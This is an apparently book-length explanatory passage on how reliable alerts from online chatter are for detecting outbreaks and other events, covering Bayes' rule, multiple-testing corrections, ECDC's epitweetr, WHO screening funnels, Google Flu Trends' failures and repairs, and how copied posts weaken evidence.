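Axelsson also expected a low PPV to lead the person on duty to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

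An alert from a second source can make a real event much more probable. Suppose another detector with the same error rates monitors calls to an emergency line and also issues an alert. The odds of a real event rise from 1:101 to 99:101, a probability of about 50%. A third such alert would raise the probability to 99%. As in the Japanese system, this works only if the sources' errors are independent. If the second detector uses the same posts as the first, its alert has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the probability stays near 1%.

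The absence of an alert is much more trustworthy than an alert. In the worked case, the chance that an event has happened when there is no alert is about 1 in 990,000. Much of this reliability comes from the rarity of events, since a person who knew only the base rate could say "nothing has happened" and be right 9,999 times in 10,000.

Most of the USGS detector's alerts are correct, largely because earthquakes are common. If people somewhere in the world feel and tweet about five earthquakes a day, as the earlier guess about the detector implies, one falls in about 1 of every 144 two-minute windows. A likelihood ratio of 1,400 then gives odds of about 10 to 1 that an alert is correct. These odds have to agree with the detector's record, because the 1,400 came from the same data, but the calculation separates the two reasons for the detector's success. The evidence was 14 times as strong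 as in the worked case, and the event was about 70 times as common.

### Many tests at once

Suppose a program follows 70 diseases and other health topics in 200 countries. That makes 14,000 daily counts to test. At ECDC's default false positive rate of 2.5%, chance alone would produce 350 false alerts a day.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alert rate by the number of tests. Dividing 2.5% by 200 countries gives a rate of 0.0125% for each count, so the 14,000 counts produce an average of 1.75 false alerts a day. Dividing by all 14,000 would reduce that to an average of one every 40 days. The average stays the same even when the counts rise and fall together, as when the whole world is talking about one disease, but the false alerts then come in clusters.

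The correction makes the detector miss more real events. The topic in the earlier moving-baseline example averaged 22 posts a day, and 31 posts would set off an alert. At a rate of 0.0125%, the multiplier t rises from 2.447 to about 7.7, and an alert takes 48 posts. An outbreak that raised the count to 40 would no longer set off an alert.

The seven-day baseline is responsible for much of this, because a week of data says so little about how large a freak fluctuation can be. If the program knew the true mean and standard deviation, the multiplier would rise only from 1.96 to 3.66. Even then the losses are heavy for small events. Suppose ten real outbreaks are under way in different countries, and each raises the day's chatter by three standard deviations:

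| | Outbreaks detected | False alerts | PPV over all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.5 of 10 | 350 | 2.4% |
| Divided by 200 countries | 2.5 of 10 | 1.75 | 59% |

The corrected program is much easier to work with, but it misses six outbreaks that the uncorrected one would have caught. It still detects most larger spikes. For a rise of five standard deviations, sensitivity falls only from 99.9% to 91%.

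The 350 false alerts include only those due to chance. Real increases in posting can also cause false alerts, such as when a joke triples the number of posts or when two countries with the same word in their headlines play a football match. A stricter limit stops some of these spikes, but the correction doesn't guarantee how many, so somebody still has to read the posts.

### One detector, two PPVs

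ECDC had people do this for its earlier program, epitweetr, which applied a version of the same moving-baseline rule to Twitter. In *Epitweetr*, Espinosa, Wijermans and colleagues (2022) examined the 11,313 alerts the program issued for 70 topics on working days between 19 October and 30 November 2020, or about 365 a day. The closeness to 350 is probably a coincidence, since real tweet counts don't follow the assumptions behind that figure and the program tested whole continents as well as countries.

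Experts first looked at the details in each alert email, such as the place and the most frequent words, and set aside every alert that didn't seem to meet ECDC's criteria for a public health threat. This left 448 signals. The experts then found the tweets behind each signal and looked for confirmation from an official source. They verified 334 signals as events and rejected 114.

A program that announced every alert as news would have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 3.0%, which is 334 divided by all 11,313 alerts. The PPV rises to 74.6% when the 334 is divided by only the 448 signals.

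By Bayes' rule, the experts' first reading improved the odds that an alert was real by a factor of about 96, from 334:10,979 to 334:114, if none of the alerts they put aside was real. A glance at a list of words therefore improved the odds about as much as the second detector in the worked case. At that stage the experts had only the alerts' own contents and enough knowledge to see that most of the alerts had nothing to do with an outbreak.

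That calculation assumes that the 10,865 alerts the experts put aside were all false, but the experts never investigated them. Some may have reflected real events that were too minor to meet the criteria, and a few may have reflected real threats despite their uninformative words. If 5% were real, the PPV over all alerts would be nearly 8% instead of 3.0%. The experts could have narrowed this down with little work by investigating a random sample. If they had investigated 300 of these alerts and found no real events, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were real.

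The size of a spike was a weaker guide than one might expect. Of the 448 signals, 49 consisted of a single tweet, and 24 of those were real events. Among signals with more than one tweet, 310 of 399 were real, or 78%. Requiring at least two tweets would have removed 22% of the false signals but also 7% of the real events. Single tweets probably did so well partly because local and national health authorities post on Twitter themselves, and one post from a health ministry can be stronger evidence than a thousand from the public. But these 49 signals had already passed the experts' review, so the result doesn't mean that half of all single-tweet alerts were real.

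The 334 events also included many duplicates. One hantavirus case could produce separate alerts for Argentina, South America and the Americas, and more on later days. Espinosa and colleagues compared the program with experts who searched Twitter by hand. Both methods found 149 of the same events, but removing duplicates left only 16. If the rest shrank in the same proportion, the 334 would be about 36 different events. The PPV still fairly describes the emails, but it is based on far fewer distinct events than it seems to be.

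The abstract gives the program's sensitivity as 78.6% and the manual search's as 47.9%. These are shares of the 570 signals found by either method, including the false ones, so a method could raise its score by producing more false signals. Counting only the 454 verified events narrows the gap to 74% for the program and 59% for the manual search. These figures still leave out events that both methods missed. Of the 269 events that people found by hand, the program found 149, or 55%, which may be the best available estimate of how much it caught. The program did worse than the manual search on COVID-19 because its search terms were too general for a disease so widely discussed on Twitter.

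The program also made location errors, identifying the right country for only 30% of a sample of 1,200 tweets. It could mistake the Spanish word "real" for the city of Ciudad Real, and it failed to place tweets about the American president in the United States. Such errors can assign a real outbreak to the wrong country or create a spike in a country that has no outbreak.

### Reading more sources

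Another way to raise the PPV is to be choosy about what enters the stream. Germany's national public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, tested this with the WHO's open-source monitoring system. Its staff normally read a filtered page, or "board", of articles from 56 chosen sources. For two weeks in July 2023, an evaluator also read a broad board with more than 1,000 sources. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, compared how many of the 20 threats that the team reported in those weeks appeared on each board by the day of screening:

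| | Filtered board | Broad board |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Reported threats included | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 80% |
| Threats per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The broad board contained one more threat and 34,408 more articles. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues report this as a 35-fold increase, though their counts give about 31. The broad board also picked up threats half a day sooner at the median. For a team with one officer on duty each morning, that isn't worth the extra reading, and they recommend the filtered board. The tradeoff would be different for a program that could read 35,000 articles in a few minutes at little cost and made few errors. If it wrongly flagged 1% of articles, it would pass on about 355 false items along with the 16 threats.

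Filtering raised the base rate in Bayes' rule. The officer recognized threats equally well on both boards, but an article from a chosen source was about 29 times as likely to report one. However, chosen sources can become inactive without anyone noticing. When the institute checked its 56 sources that December, only 35 were still active.

Twenty threats are too few to show which board is more sensitive. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 53% to 88% for the filtered board and 58% to 92% for the broad one. Both sensitivities are probably overestimated, because the 20 threats were the ones the team had reported, and there was no independent list of those it should have reported. The four threats that neither board picked up came from restricted official channels, and reading more public articles would not have replaced those channels.

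The German figure of 13.2 per 1,000 also isn't directly comparable with ECDC's 3.0%. It includes each threat once, even if ten articles mentioned it, while ECDC's figure includes the same event each time an alert led to it.

### Nine million items a month

*Data for Global Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence*, a WHO presentation (Fitzner, 2025), reports that WHO's systems retrieve about 9 million pieces of information every month. Staff scan 60,000 signals, identify about 1,000 as relevant, highlight 40 events and verify 35 new ones. That is one verified event for about every 257,000 pieces of information retrieved.

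WHO's *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025), the Director-General's report to the World Health Assembly, supports the bottom of this funnel. It counts 494 verified threats in 2024, about 41 a month. It also counts more than 1.2 million analysed signals, about 100,000 a month, which is the same order of magnitude as Fitzner's 60,000. It has no figure for items retrieved, so it doesn't confirm the 9 million.

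The weekly counts from 2026 fit less well. At 604,000 to 672,000 raw signals a week, WHO would screen just under 3 million a month, which matches neither the 9 million nor the 60,000. At two to four verified events a week, it would verify 9 to 17 a month. WHO probably draws the boundaries between stages differently in the weekly bulletin, so a change in the funnel's ratios from one year to the next may not reflect a change in the world's health.

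The ratio of 35 in 9 million is also not a PPV. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts discard some potential signals as irrelevant, watch others for up to a week or two, and ask the country concerned to verify the rest. A discarded item may be a true report of a disease that is common in that place. Governments also notify WHO of outbreaks, and WHO treats these as events directly, so some verified events may never have been among the 9 million items.

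South Korea's disease agency uses the same monitoring system and found a much higher yield. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* reports 99,945 items between June and October 2023, of which 2,844 met the selection criteria and 425 proved to be events that could threaten the country. The different starting points explain much of the spread:

| Denominator | Events or threats | Items for each one |
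|---|---|---|
| ECDC's alerts | 334 of 11,313 | 34 |
| Articles on the German filtered board | 15 of 1,138 | 76 |
| Items on South Korea's dashboard | 425 of 99,945 | 235 |
| Articles on the German broad board | 16 of 35,546 | 2,200 |
| Everything WHO retrieves in a month | 35 of 9 million | 257,000 |

ECDC's program had already counted the tweets and applied a threshold before its rate was calculated, while WHO's 9 million items had gone through almost no filtering. An AI system that reads raw posts also starts with unfiltered data, so it belongs near the bottom of this table.

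### Choosing a base rate

These calculations need a starting probability, and often nobody has measured one. Axelsson called his own starting probabilities subjective and wanted future work to get them from observed frequencies or from a model of how intrusions happen. To use frequencies, someone has to choose which past cases to count, which statisticians call the reference class, and reasonable people can disagree about that choice.

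The Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared in May 2026 shows how much can depend on this. Its cause is the Bundibugyo virus, one of several that cause Ebola disease. Genetic evidence suggests the virus had been circulating since early or mid-March, but the first alert came on 5 May, and laboratory confirmation followed ten days later. By 12 November, WHO had counted 11,228 confirmed cases and 5,475 deaths.

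Suppose a detector with the worked case's 99% sensitivity and 1% false positive rate had checked the whole country once a week and issued an alert that March. One possible reference class is Bundibugyo outbreaks, of which there had been two since the virus first appeared in 2007, or about one every 490 weeks. Another is all Ebola outbreaks in the country, of which there had been 16 since 1976, or about one every 160 weeks.

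| Reference class | Base rate per week | After one alert | After a second, independent alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundibugyo outbreaks | 1 in 490 | 17% | 95% |
| All Ebola outbreaks in the country | 1 in 160 | 38% | 98% |

The second class is better for deciding whether to send a team, since the team would go whichever Ebola virus it was. The choice of class matters much less once the evidence is strong. After one alert the two answers differ by a factor of more than two, but after two alerts they are nearly the same. When people can't agree on a base rate, getting more independent evidence is often quicker than settling the argument.

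The base rate also has to refer to the same unit as the alert. The country has roughly 500 health zones, so an Ebola outbreak starts in any given zone in about 1 of every 80,000 weeks. If the detector checked each zone separately with the same error rates, an alert would mean about a 0.1% chance that an outbreak had started in that zone, and there would be five false alerts a week across the country. This long-run rate no longer applies once an outbreak is under way. By mid-August the virus had reached 56 health zones, and the chance that it would appear in a neighbouring one was far higher than 1 in 80,000.

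A new kind of event has no past cases. Before 2007, no Bundibugyo outbreak had been recorded. A system that took zero as its base rate could never have detected the first one, because zero odds remain zero whatever the likelihood ratio. The actual discovery was slow for other reasons. According to WHO, an alert on 2 August 2007 led to an inconclusive investigation, a second alert followed on 5 November after 20 deaths, and laboratory work identified the new virus on 29 November.

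When an event has no past cases, a system can usually estimate its probability from a broader class of events. In August 2007, nobody could have given a base rate for a virus that had no name, but health workers had seen many clusters of severe fever and unexplained death, some of which had turned out to be dangerous epidemics. A system can assign a sensible probability to "a serious outbreak of unknown cause" without identifying the virus. In 2026, the first laboratory tests covered only the Zaire species of Ebola virus, so it would have been a mistake to treat their negative results as evidence against Ebola in general.

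If no broader class is available, a formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough starting value. It estimates the probability of an event in the next year as (events + 1) ÷ (years + 2), so 50 years without an event give 1 in 52, or 1.9%. The formula assumes that every possible rate is equally plausible before seeing the data. It would therefore also give 1.9% for a volcanic eruption in Denmark after 50 years without one, which is much too high. An estimate based on some knowledge of geology would be better.

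The best guide to whether an alert is true is usually the detector's own record, once it has been running for a while. If 3.0% of past alerts led to verified events, that is a reasonable first estimate for the next alert. This figure already includes the evidence of the alert, so multiplying it by the detector's likelihood ratio would count the alert twice. Grouping similar alerts can improve the estimate, but it leaves fewer cases in each group. At ECDC, the estimate would be about 49% for a single-tweet signal and 78% for a larger one. With only 49 single-tweet signals, though, the true share could easily be anywhere between 35% and 63%, and splitting them again by disease and country would leave groups of one or two.

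## How does public attention get mistaken for the event?

A detector's past accuracy is a good guide to its next alert only while people keep posting and searching for the same reasons. Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate influenza from searches. It failed when people's reasons for searching changed. It missed the first wave of a pandemic in 2009, and less than four years later it estimated flu at more than twice its measured level. Many of the people searching during the second failure were probably not ill, but had heard about the flu on the news or been prompted to search by Google's own website.

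### From searches to doctor visits

Google built Flu Trends to predict the share of visits to a network of doctors that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure every week, but with a delay of one to two weeks, and Google hoped to estimate it within about a day. The figure is only a rough measure of flu, because many ill people never see a doctor and other viruses cause the same symptoms.

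Its engineers began with 50 million of the most common searches in the United States. They calculated each one's share of all searches, week by week, so that growth in the use of Google would not look like an epidemic. They then tested every search separately to see how closely its rises and falls matched the CDC's figures in nine regions, and ranked the searches by the result. Adding together the top 45 gave the best fit on data held back from the fitting. The combined share went into a formula with a single multiplier, α:

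log-odds of a flu visit = α × log-odds of a flu search + error

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If the odds that a search is about flu double, the formula multiplies the estimated odds of a flu visit by 2^α, regardless of why people searched. On 42 weeks of new data from 2007–08, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

This test was easier than it seems. The engineers had chosen the searches using 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions), which covered only four winters. With 50 million candidates, some searches will match four flu seasons by coincidence. If one irrelevant search in a million did so, there would be 50 of them, enough to fill all 45 places. "High school basketball" reached the top 100 because its season coincides with flu season, and it stayed out of the formula only because it ranked too low. A model built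 on such coincidences is overfitted, and it can fail as soon as they end. Data from the winter of 2007–08 could not reveal this problem, because the flu and basketball seasons coincided again.

### The pandemic that came in spring

Swine flu, a new strain of influenza, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the correlation between Google's estimates of flu-like illness and the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 during its first wave. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Google's estimates showed only 3% of that spring's rise in flu-like illness above the seasonal norm. In New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits at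 the peak, while Google's estimate for New York State reached only 1.4%.

The choice of searches explains much of why the system missed the outbreak. Almost half of the formula's search volume concerned complications of flu, including the misspelling "pnumonia", and only 8% concerned flu symptoms. During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than the number of doctor visits would have predicted. The public was paying intense attention to the outbreak and searched for "swine flu" in large numbers, but the formula left the phrase out because searches for it had not risen and fallen with flu in earlier years.

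In September 2009, Google switched to a model based on about 160 searches, most of them about symptoms. Cook and colleagues report that its correlation with the CDC's figures in the first wave was 0.95. But Google had used data from that wave to build the model, so the result doesn't show that the model would have caught the outbreak as it happened. The calculation also leaves out the two weeks around the start of May because media attention was so intense. Those weeks would have been the best test of whether a scare would distort the model's estimates.

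### The winter of 2012–13

The new model worked fairly well at first. Its failure came in the winter of 2012–13, according to figures that Google's engineers published in Copeland, Romano and colleagues, *Google Disease Trends* (2013):

| Week starting | CDC figure | Google's estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 6.07% | 7.90% | 30% |
| 30 December | 4.65% | 8.62% | 85% |
| 6 January | 4.33% | 10.11% | 133% |
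| 13 January | 4.52% | 10.56% | 134% |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 9.41% | 123% |

Google's flu estimate kept rising for three weeks after the CDC's figure peaked at Christmas. The CDC's peak was partly artificial, because people put off routine appointments over the holidays, which makes flu a larger share of the remaining visits. But the holidays can't explain Google's estimate of more than 10% in mid-January.

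Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates of the season's excess illness totaled 2.68 times the measured amount, yet the squared correlation between the estimates and the measurements was 0.90. Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, regardless of their levels. For example, estimates of 2%, 4% and 6% correlate perfectly with true values of 1%, 2% and 3%.

Copeland and colleagues at Google concluded that Google Flu Trends' estimates were wrong in 2012–13 because heavy news coverage of the flu had led worried people to search for it. The system had a filter for such surges, but it was designed for the usual ones, which last three to seven days. That season the searches stayed high throughout, and the filter did not remove them.

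Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) replied in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the problem began long before the media scare in the winter of 2012–13. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, and the scare can't have caused errors that began in 2011. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was already about 65% too high. Few people noticed because there was little flu that winter, so the error was only about one percentage point.

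Lazer and colleagues also point out that the model had performed well during the scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009, when coverage was probably at least as heavy. This argument is weaker because the model's good results for those periods were partly hindsight. Google built it in September 2009 from data that included both scares.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) presents evidence that Google Flu Trends' errors may instead have come from changes to the search engine. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches to users. In February 2012, it reported showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms like "fever" and "cough". A person with a cold might follow one of these suggestions and add to the count of flu searches. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the errors. The timing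 fits the first change, but the second came too late to explain the error of January 2012. Nobody outside Google could test the idea properly, because the company never published its list of searches.

Overfitting explains the 2009 miss better than it explains the later overestimates, since accidental matches should produce errors in both directions. But Google's model made the overestimates worse by adding all the searches together, so a surge in a few popular ones could push up the whole estimate. Copeland and colleagues tried elastic net, which gives each search its own weight and shrinks the weights of the less useful ones. It would have given 5.82% for the week of 13 January, removing more than three-quarters of the overestimate. They compared several methods after the season was over, so this result probably overstates how well elastic net would have performed during the season.

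No single explanation fits all the evidence. A change to the website in 2011 should have inflated the estimates by a similar proportion every week, but the overestimate grew from 30% to 134% in three weeks around the New Year. Public alarm explains that sudden growth much better, though changes to the website better explain the two years of high readings. Alarm over a bad flu season probably added to an existing error.

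In October 2013, Google announced a flu model that used elastic net and gave less weight to searches during heavy news coverage. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were still too high in 23 of the first 31 weeks of the next season. They also warned that discounting these searches could make the model underestimate severe epidemics, which bring heavy coverage too. Google revised the model once more in 2014 and shut the service down in 2015.

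### What do searches add to a plain baseline?

An estimate from chatter is useful only if it is more accurate than one people could make without the chatter. For flu, the simplest alternative is to assume that this week's figure will be the same as last week's. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested this rule against Google Flu Trends from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38. The CDC later revises its figures, so a fairer test gives the rule only the numbers available at the time. In that test, the rule's average error was 0.27 points, compared with 0.42 for Google over the same weeks.

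The rule does well because flu usually changes little from one week to the next, and the rule's average error equals the average weekly change. Several forecasters replied, mostly accepting the rule as a benchmark but disputing what its success meant.

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the rule performs better because it adapts, not because it is simple. If the level of flu suddenly shifts, the rule is wrong once and then starts from the new level, while a model tied to an old relationship can stay wrong for months. A forecast that always gave the long-run average would be just as simple and usually much worse. Castle adds that the rule performs very badly during exponential growth. If illness doubles every week, last week's figure is always half of this week's.

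Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that the test covered only one disease series and that the rule gives a single number without its uncertainty. They favour combining several models, whose errors may partly cancel out. Moss, in *Commentary on “Transparent modeling of influenza incidence”*, considers a one-week lead too short to guide an outbreak response.

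In their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues proposed a version of the rule that adds 44% of the latest weekly change to last week's figure. This reduced the average error to 0.17 but helps only a little with Castle's objection. If illness rises from 4 to 8 and then to 16, the improved rule predicts 9.8 for the third week, still 39% too low.

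The original rule has a more basic defect for detecting events. It always predicts no change, so it can never reveal an outbreak before the official figures do. A forecaster can miss every turning point and still have a low average error, because most weeks are not turning points. Searches could be most useful in the few weeks before the official figures jump, but an average over eight years gives those weeks little weight.

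The obvious next step is to use both sources. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, took the level of flu from the CDC and only the latest change from Google:

estimate = last week's CDC figure × (1 + 0.65 × relative change in Google's estimate)

Suppose the CDC reported 4% last week and Google's estimate has risen from 8% to 10%, an increase of 25%. The formula gives 4% × (1 + 0.65 × 0.25), or 4.65%. Google's figures are about twice as high as they should be, but this doesn't affect the result if they are too high by the same proportion in both weeks.

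Over 147 weeks, the root-mean-square error was about 1.10 points for Google alone, 0.34 for the previous week's CDC figure and 0.29 for the two combined. Searches therefore added some information, but the improvement was modest, and most of the accuracy came from the official data. The correction could have been made before the 2012–13 season, since using only earlier data gives a multiplier of 0.66 instead of 0.65. With the correction, the estimated peak that winter would have been 2% too low instead of 74% too high.

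Other combinations produced larger gains. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates using the previous three weeks of official and Google figures, which reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* instead started with a model based on past flu levels and added Google's estimates. This reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model learned from.

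The most thorough repair was ARGO ("autoregression with Google search data"), which Yang, Santillana and Kou describe in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015). It combines past CDC figures, including those from earlier seasons, with the volumes of individual searches. Every week it recalculates all the weights from the latest two years of data, so a search that stops tracking flu loses its influence automatically. A penalty on large weights pushes those of unhelpful searches to zero, leaving 14 of 100 candidates on average.

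Yang and colleagues compared the methods from March 2009 to July 2015. This table shows root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, scaled so that "same as last week" has an error of 1 in each period. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| Last three CDC figures | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
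| Last three CDC figures and Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Adding Google Flu Trends to the last three CDC figures reduced the error by 5% over the whole period. The error fell by 29% in the pandemic, when flu behaved unusually, but rose by 7% in 2012–13, when the public behaved unusually. The pandemic result somewhat overstates the benefit, because Google had built its revised model partly from that outbreak. ARGO did much better overall, but searches don't account for all of the improvement, since it also used a longer history of official figures.

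Public attention also affected ARGO's estimates. The surge in searches in 2012–13 made it miss the peak by a week. When swine flu arrived in 2009, its estimate was too low because it relied on the ordinary seasonal pattern, and it took a week to shift weight from past figures to searches. ARGO could correct itself in both cases because a new official figure arrived every week. A system that watches for explosions or chemical leaks has no such figure to learn from.

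### Sick with flu or worried about it

Another approach is to remove posts that show only attention to an event, then count the rest. This is easier with posts than with searches, because a post often reveals why somebody mentioned flu. Lamb, Paul and Dredze, in *Separating Fact from Fear* (2013), sorted tweets about flu into reports of infection and expressions of awareness, such as worry about catching it. Of nearly 12,000 labelled tweets, 47% expressed awareness. The share among all flu tweets may differ, because they had collected tweets containing words such as "worried" and "scared".

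Keyword matching can't distinguish tweets that report an infection from tweets that only show awareness of flu. Lamb and colleagues give the examples "A little worried about the swine flu epidemic!" and "Robbie might have swine flu. I'm worried." Both mention worry and swine flu, but only the second reports a possible case. The researchers trained one classifier to find tweets about flu and another to separate infection from awareness. Besides short sequences of words, the classifiers used lists of related words and simple grammatical clues, such as whether "flu" was used as a noun, as in "I hate this flu", or described another noun, as in "I hate this flu hype".

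In the mild 2011–12 flu season, the count of infection tweets had a correlation of 0.80 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.66 for a keyword count and 0.88 for Google Flu Trends. In 2009–10, all three were between 0.97 and 0.99, probably because swine flu was so widespread that illness and talk about it rose and fell together. The filter therefore made the most difference when there was little flu. Adding a classifier that kept only tweets about the writer's own infection lowered the 2011–12 correlation to 0.67, and Lamb and colleagues could not explain why.

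On 11 June 2009, the day WHO declared swine flu a pandemic, tweets classified as awareness of the flu rose by 282% and those classified as infection reports rose by 53%. The gap shows that the classifier was separating the two to some extent, but the announcement can't have made infections jump by half, so some awareness tweets must have been misclassified. A later version of the classifier had a precision of 74%, so about 26 of every 100 tweets it labelled as infection reports were not. If those 26 were all awareness tweets and rose by 282%, they would become 99, and the total would rise from 100 to 173 with no new infections. Misclassified tweets alone could therefore account for the whole 53% rise, and even a fairly good filter will show a false spike when attention grows fast enough.

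Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, ran that later version live during the 2012–13 season, when Google failed. Its weekly counts had a correlation of 0.93 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.75 for keyword counts. In New York City, where the health department evaluated it blind, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.72. Keyword counts jumped when the CDC issued a press release about flu in December and again when it held a press conference about bird flu in China in April, but the infection count rose only slightly or not at all. This supports part of Google's explanation, since it shows that news was driving flu chatter that season.

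Broniatowski and colleagues also examined the 13 weeks in which flu changed more than usual. The classifier's infection count moved in the same direction as flu in 11 of those weeks (85%), while the keyword count did so in six (46%), no better than chance. Random guessing would get 11 or more right only about 1% of the time, so the classifier's result is unlikely to be luck, though 13 weeks is a small sample.

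A stricter test was less favourable to the filter. Any two series that rise to a winter peak and then fall will be correlated, so Broniatowski and colleagues also removed the broad seasonal movement and compared what was left. The correlations were then 0.82 for infection tweets and 0.78 for keywords, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter clearly helped avoid false spikes caused by the news, but it's less certain that filtering improved the tracking of smaller changes in the disease.

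The location of posts can also help distinguish public attention from illness. *Towards Real-Time Measurement of Public Epidemic Awareness* (2016) reports that awareness of flu varied little between American regions in 2012–13, while infection varied much more, and that news media appeared to be the main cause of awareness. National news reaches Boston and Phoenix on the same day, but a virus usually reaches them at different times. If posts about an illness rise everywhere at once, a system should first suspect news coverage. If they rise in one city and then in its neighbours, illness becomes a likelier explanation. But local news can also cause a local spike, and contaminated food sold nationwide could make people ill in every region at once.

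### When the stream itself changes

News coverage can temporarily distort the relationship between searches and illness, which may return to normal when people lose interest. Drift, a lasting change in that relationship, is harder to see because no single day may look unusual. If a redesigned search page leads the same number of ill people to make 50% more flu searches, every later estimate will be too high. Dividing by the total number of searches doesn't help, because the redesign has changed the share of searches that concern flu. Users can also cause drift by adopting new words for an illness or moving to another platform.

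The usual defence is to keep checking the estimates against official data. When Google's estimate was far too high one week, it was usually too high the next week too. Repeated errors like these can be corrected, which made the later repairs possible. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year. Two years later, Copeland and colleagues acknowledged that the American model had not been updated annually, because the 2009 version had continued to perform well. By then the American model's estimates had been too high for most of two years.

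Google kept its list of search terms secret, which made the drift harder for outsiders to diagnose. When the service launched in 2008, the *New York Times* mentioned one of the terms, and traffic for that search rose immediately. Publishing the full list might have ruined it, because people could have run the searches out of curiosity or to manipulate the results. Lazer and colleagues accept that Google could not release individual users' data, but they object that it also withheld its measure of media coverage, which raised no privacy concerns. Independent researchers could have checked the model if Google had given them confidential access to the list.

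A monitoring system can also lose its data entirely. Epitweetr, a warning system built by the public health agency ECDC, relied on Twitter posts, which the company could withdraw at any time. After Twitter became X, the company changed the terms on which outside programs could collect posts, and epitweetr shut down for reasons unrelated to the quality of its alerts.

ECDC's newer program, episomer, collects posts from Bluesky instead of Twitter, so epitweetr's performance figures don't apply to it. Bluesky has different users, who may post about illness in different ways, and the health authorities that posted on Twitter may not post there. ECDC would have to investigate a new sample of alerts to find out how many correspond to real events, and repeat this whenever the platform changes substantially.

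## What if the chatter is copied, coordinated or machine-made?

News coverage made Google Flu Trends less accurate by prompting many separate people to search. Chatter can also grow because thousands of people repeat one post, or because one person uses a program to write hundreds. In both cases, the number of posts is a poor measure of the evidence, because a system can multiply the likelihood ratios of several reports only if the reports are independent.

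Suppose a post about an explosion is three times as likely to appear if the explosion happened as if it didn't. Ten independent posts then have a combined likelihood ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But if nine of the ten people copied the first post without checking, they would have copied it whether or not it was true. Each copy then has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio for all ten posts is only 3.

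Most real cases fall somewhere in between. This table covers ten posts about an event that had a probability of 1 in 1,000 beforehand:

| Independent sources behind the ten posts | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 243 | 20% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 69% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 98% |

Some posts are partly copied and partly independent. A person who reads about an explosion might look out of the window and be more inclined to repeat the story if there is smoke. If readers repeat a true story 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An original post with a ratio of 3, followed by nine repeats, then has a combined ratio of 3 × 1.5⁹, or about 115.

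A system rarely knows how many posts are copies, and even a slight chance of copying can make a spike much weaker evidence. Suppose a program follows ten accounts. In any hour, each has a 30% chance of posting about an explosion if there is one and a 10% chance if there isn't. If the accounts are independent, the chance that all ten post in the same hour is about 6 in a million with an explosion and 1 in 10 billion without one, so this is about 59,000 times as likely with an explosion. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that nine of the accounts repeat whatever the tenth posts, the chance of all ten posting without an explosion rises to about 1 in 10 million, and the ratio drops to 62. With a 1% chance of copying, it drops to 3.0.

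Past a certain point, more agreement weakens the evidence. With the same one-in-a-million chance of copying, the ratio falls from about 1,100 for seven posts from seven accounts to 3.1 for fifteen posts from fifteen accounts. Fifteen independent people would rarely all post within the hour, even about a real explosion, so copying becomes the better explanation whether or not the story is true.

### Signs of a common source

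Copies made with the repost button are the easiest to find because the platform records the original. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) calls an original tweet and all the retweets of it a "cascade". If ten people each tweet a rumour and nobody retweets them, there are ten cascades. If two people tweet it and each tweet starts a cascade of 100 users, there are two. If each original multiplies the odds that the event happened by 3, the ten separate tweets multiply the odds by about 59,000, while the two cascades, with 200 users between them, multiply the odds by 9.

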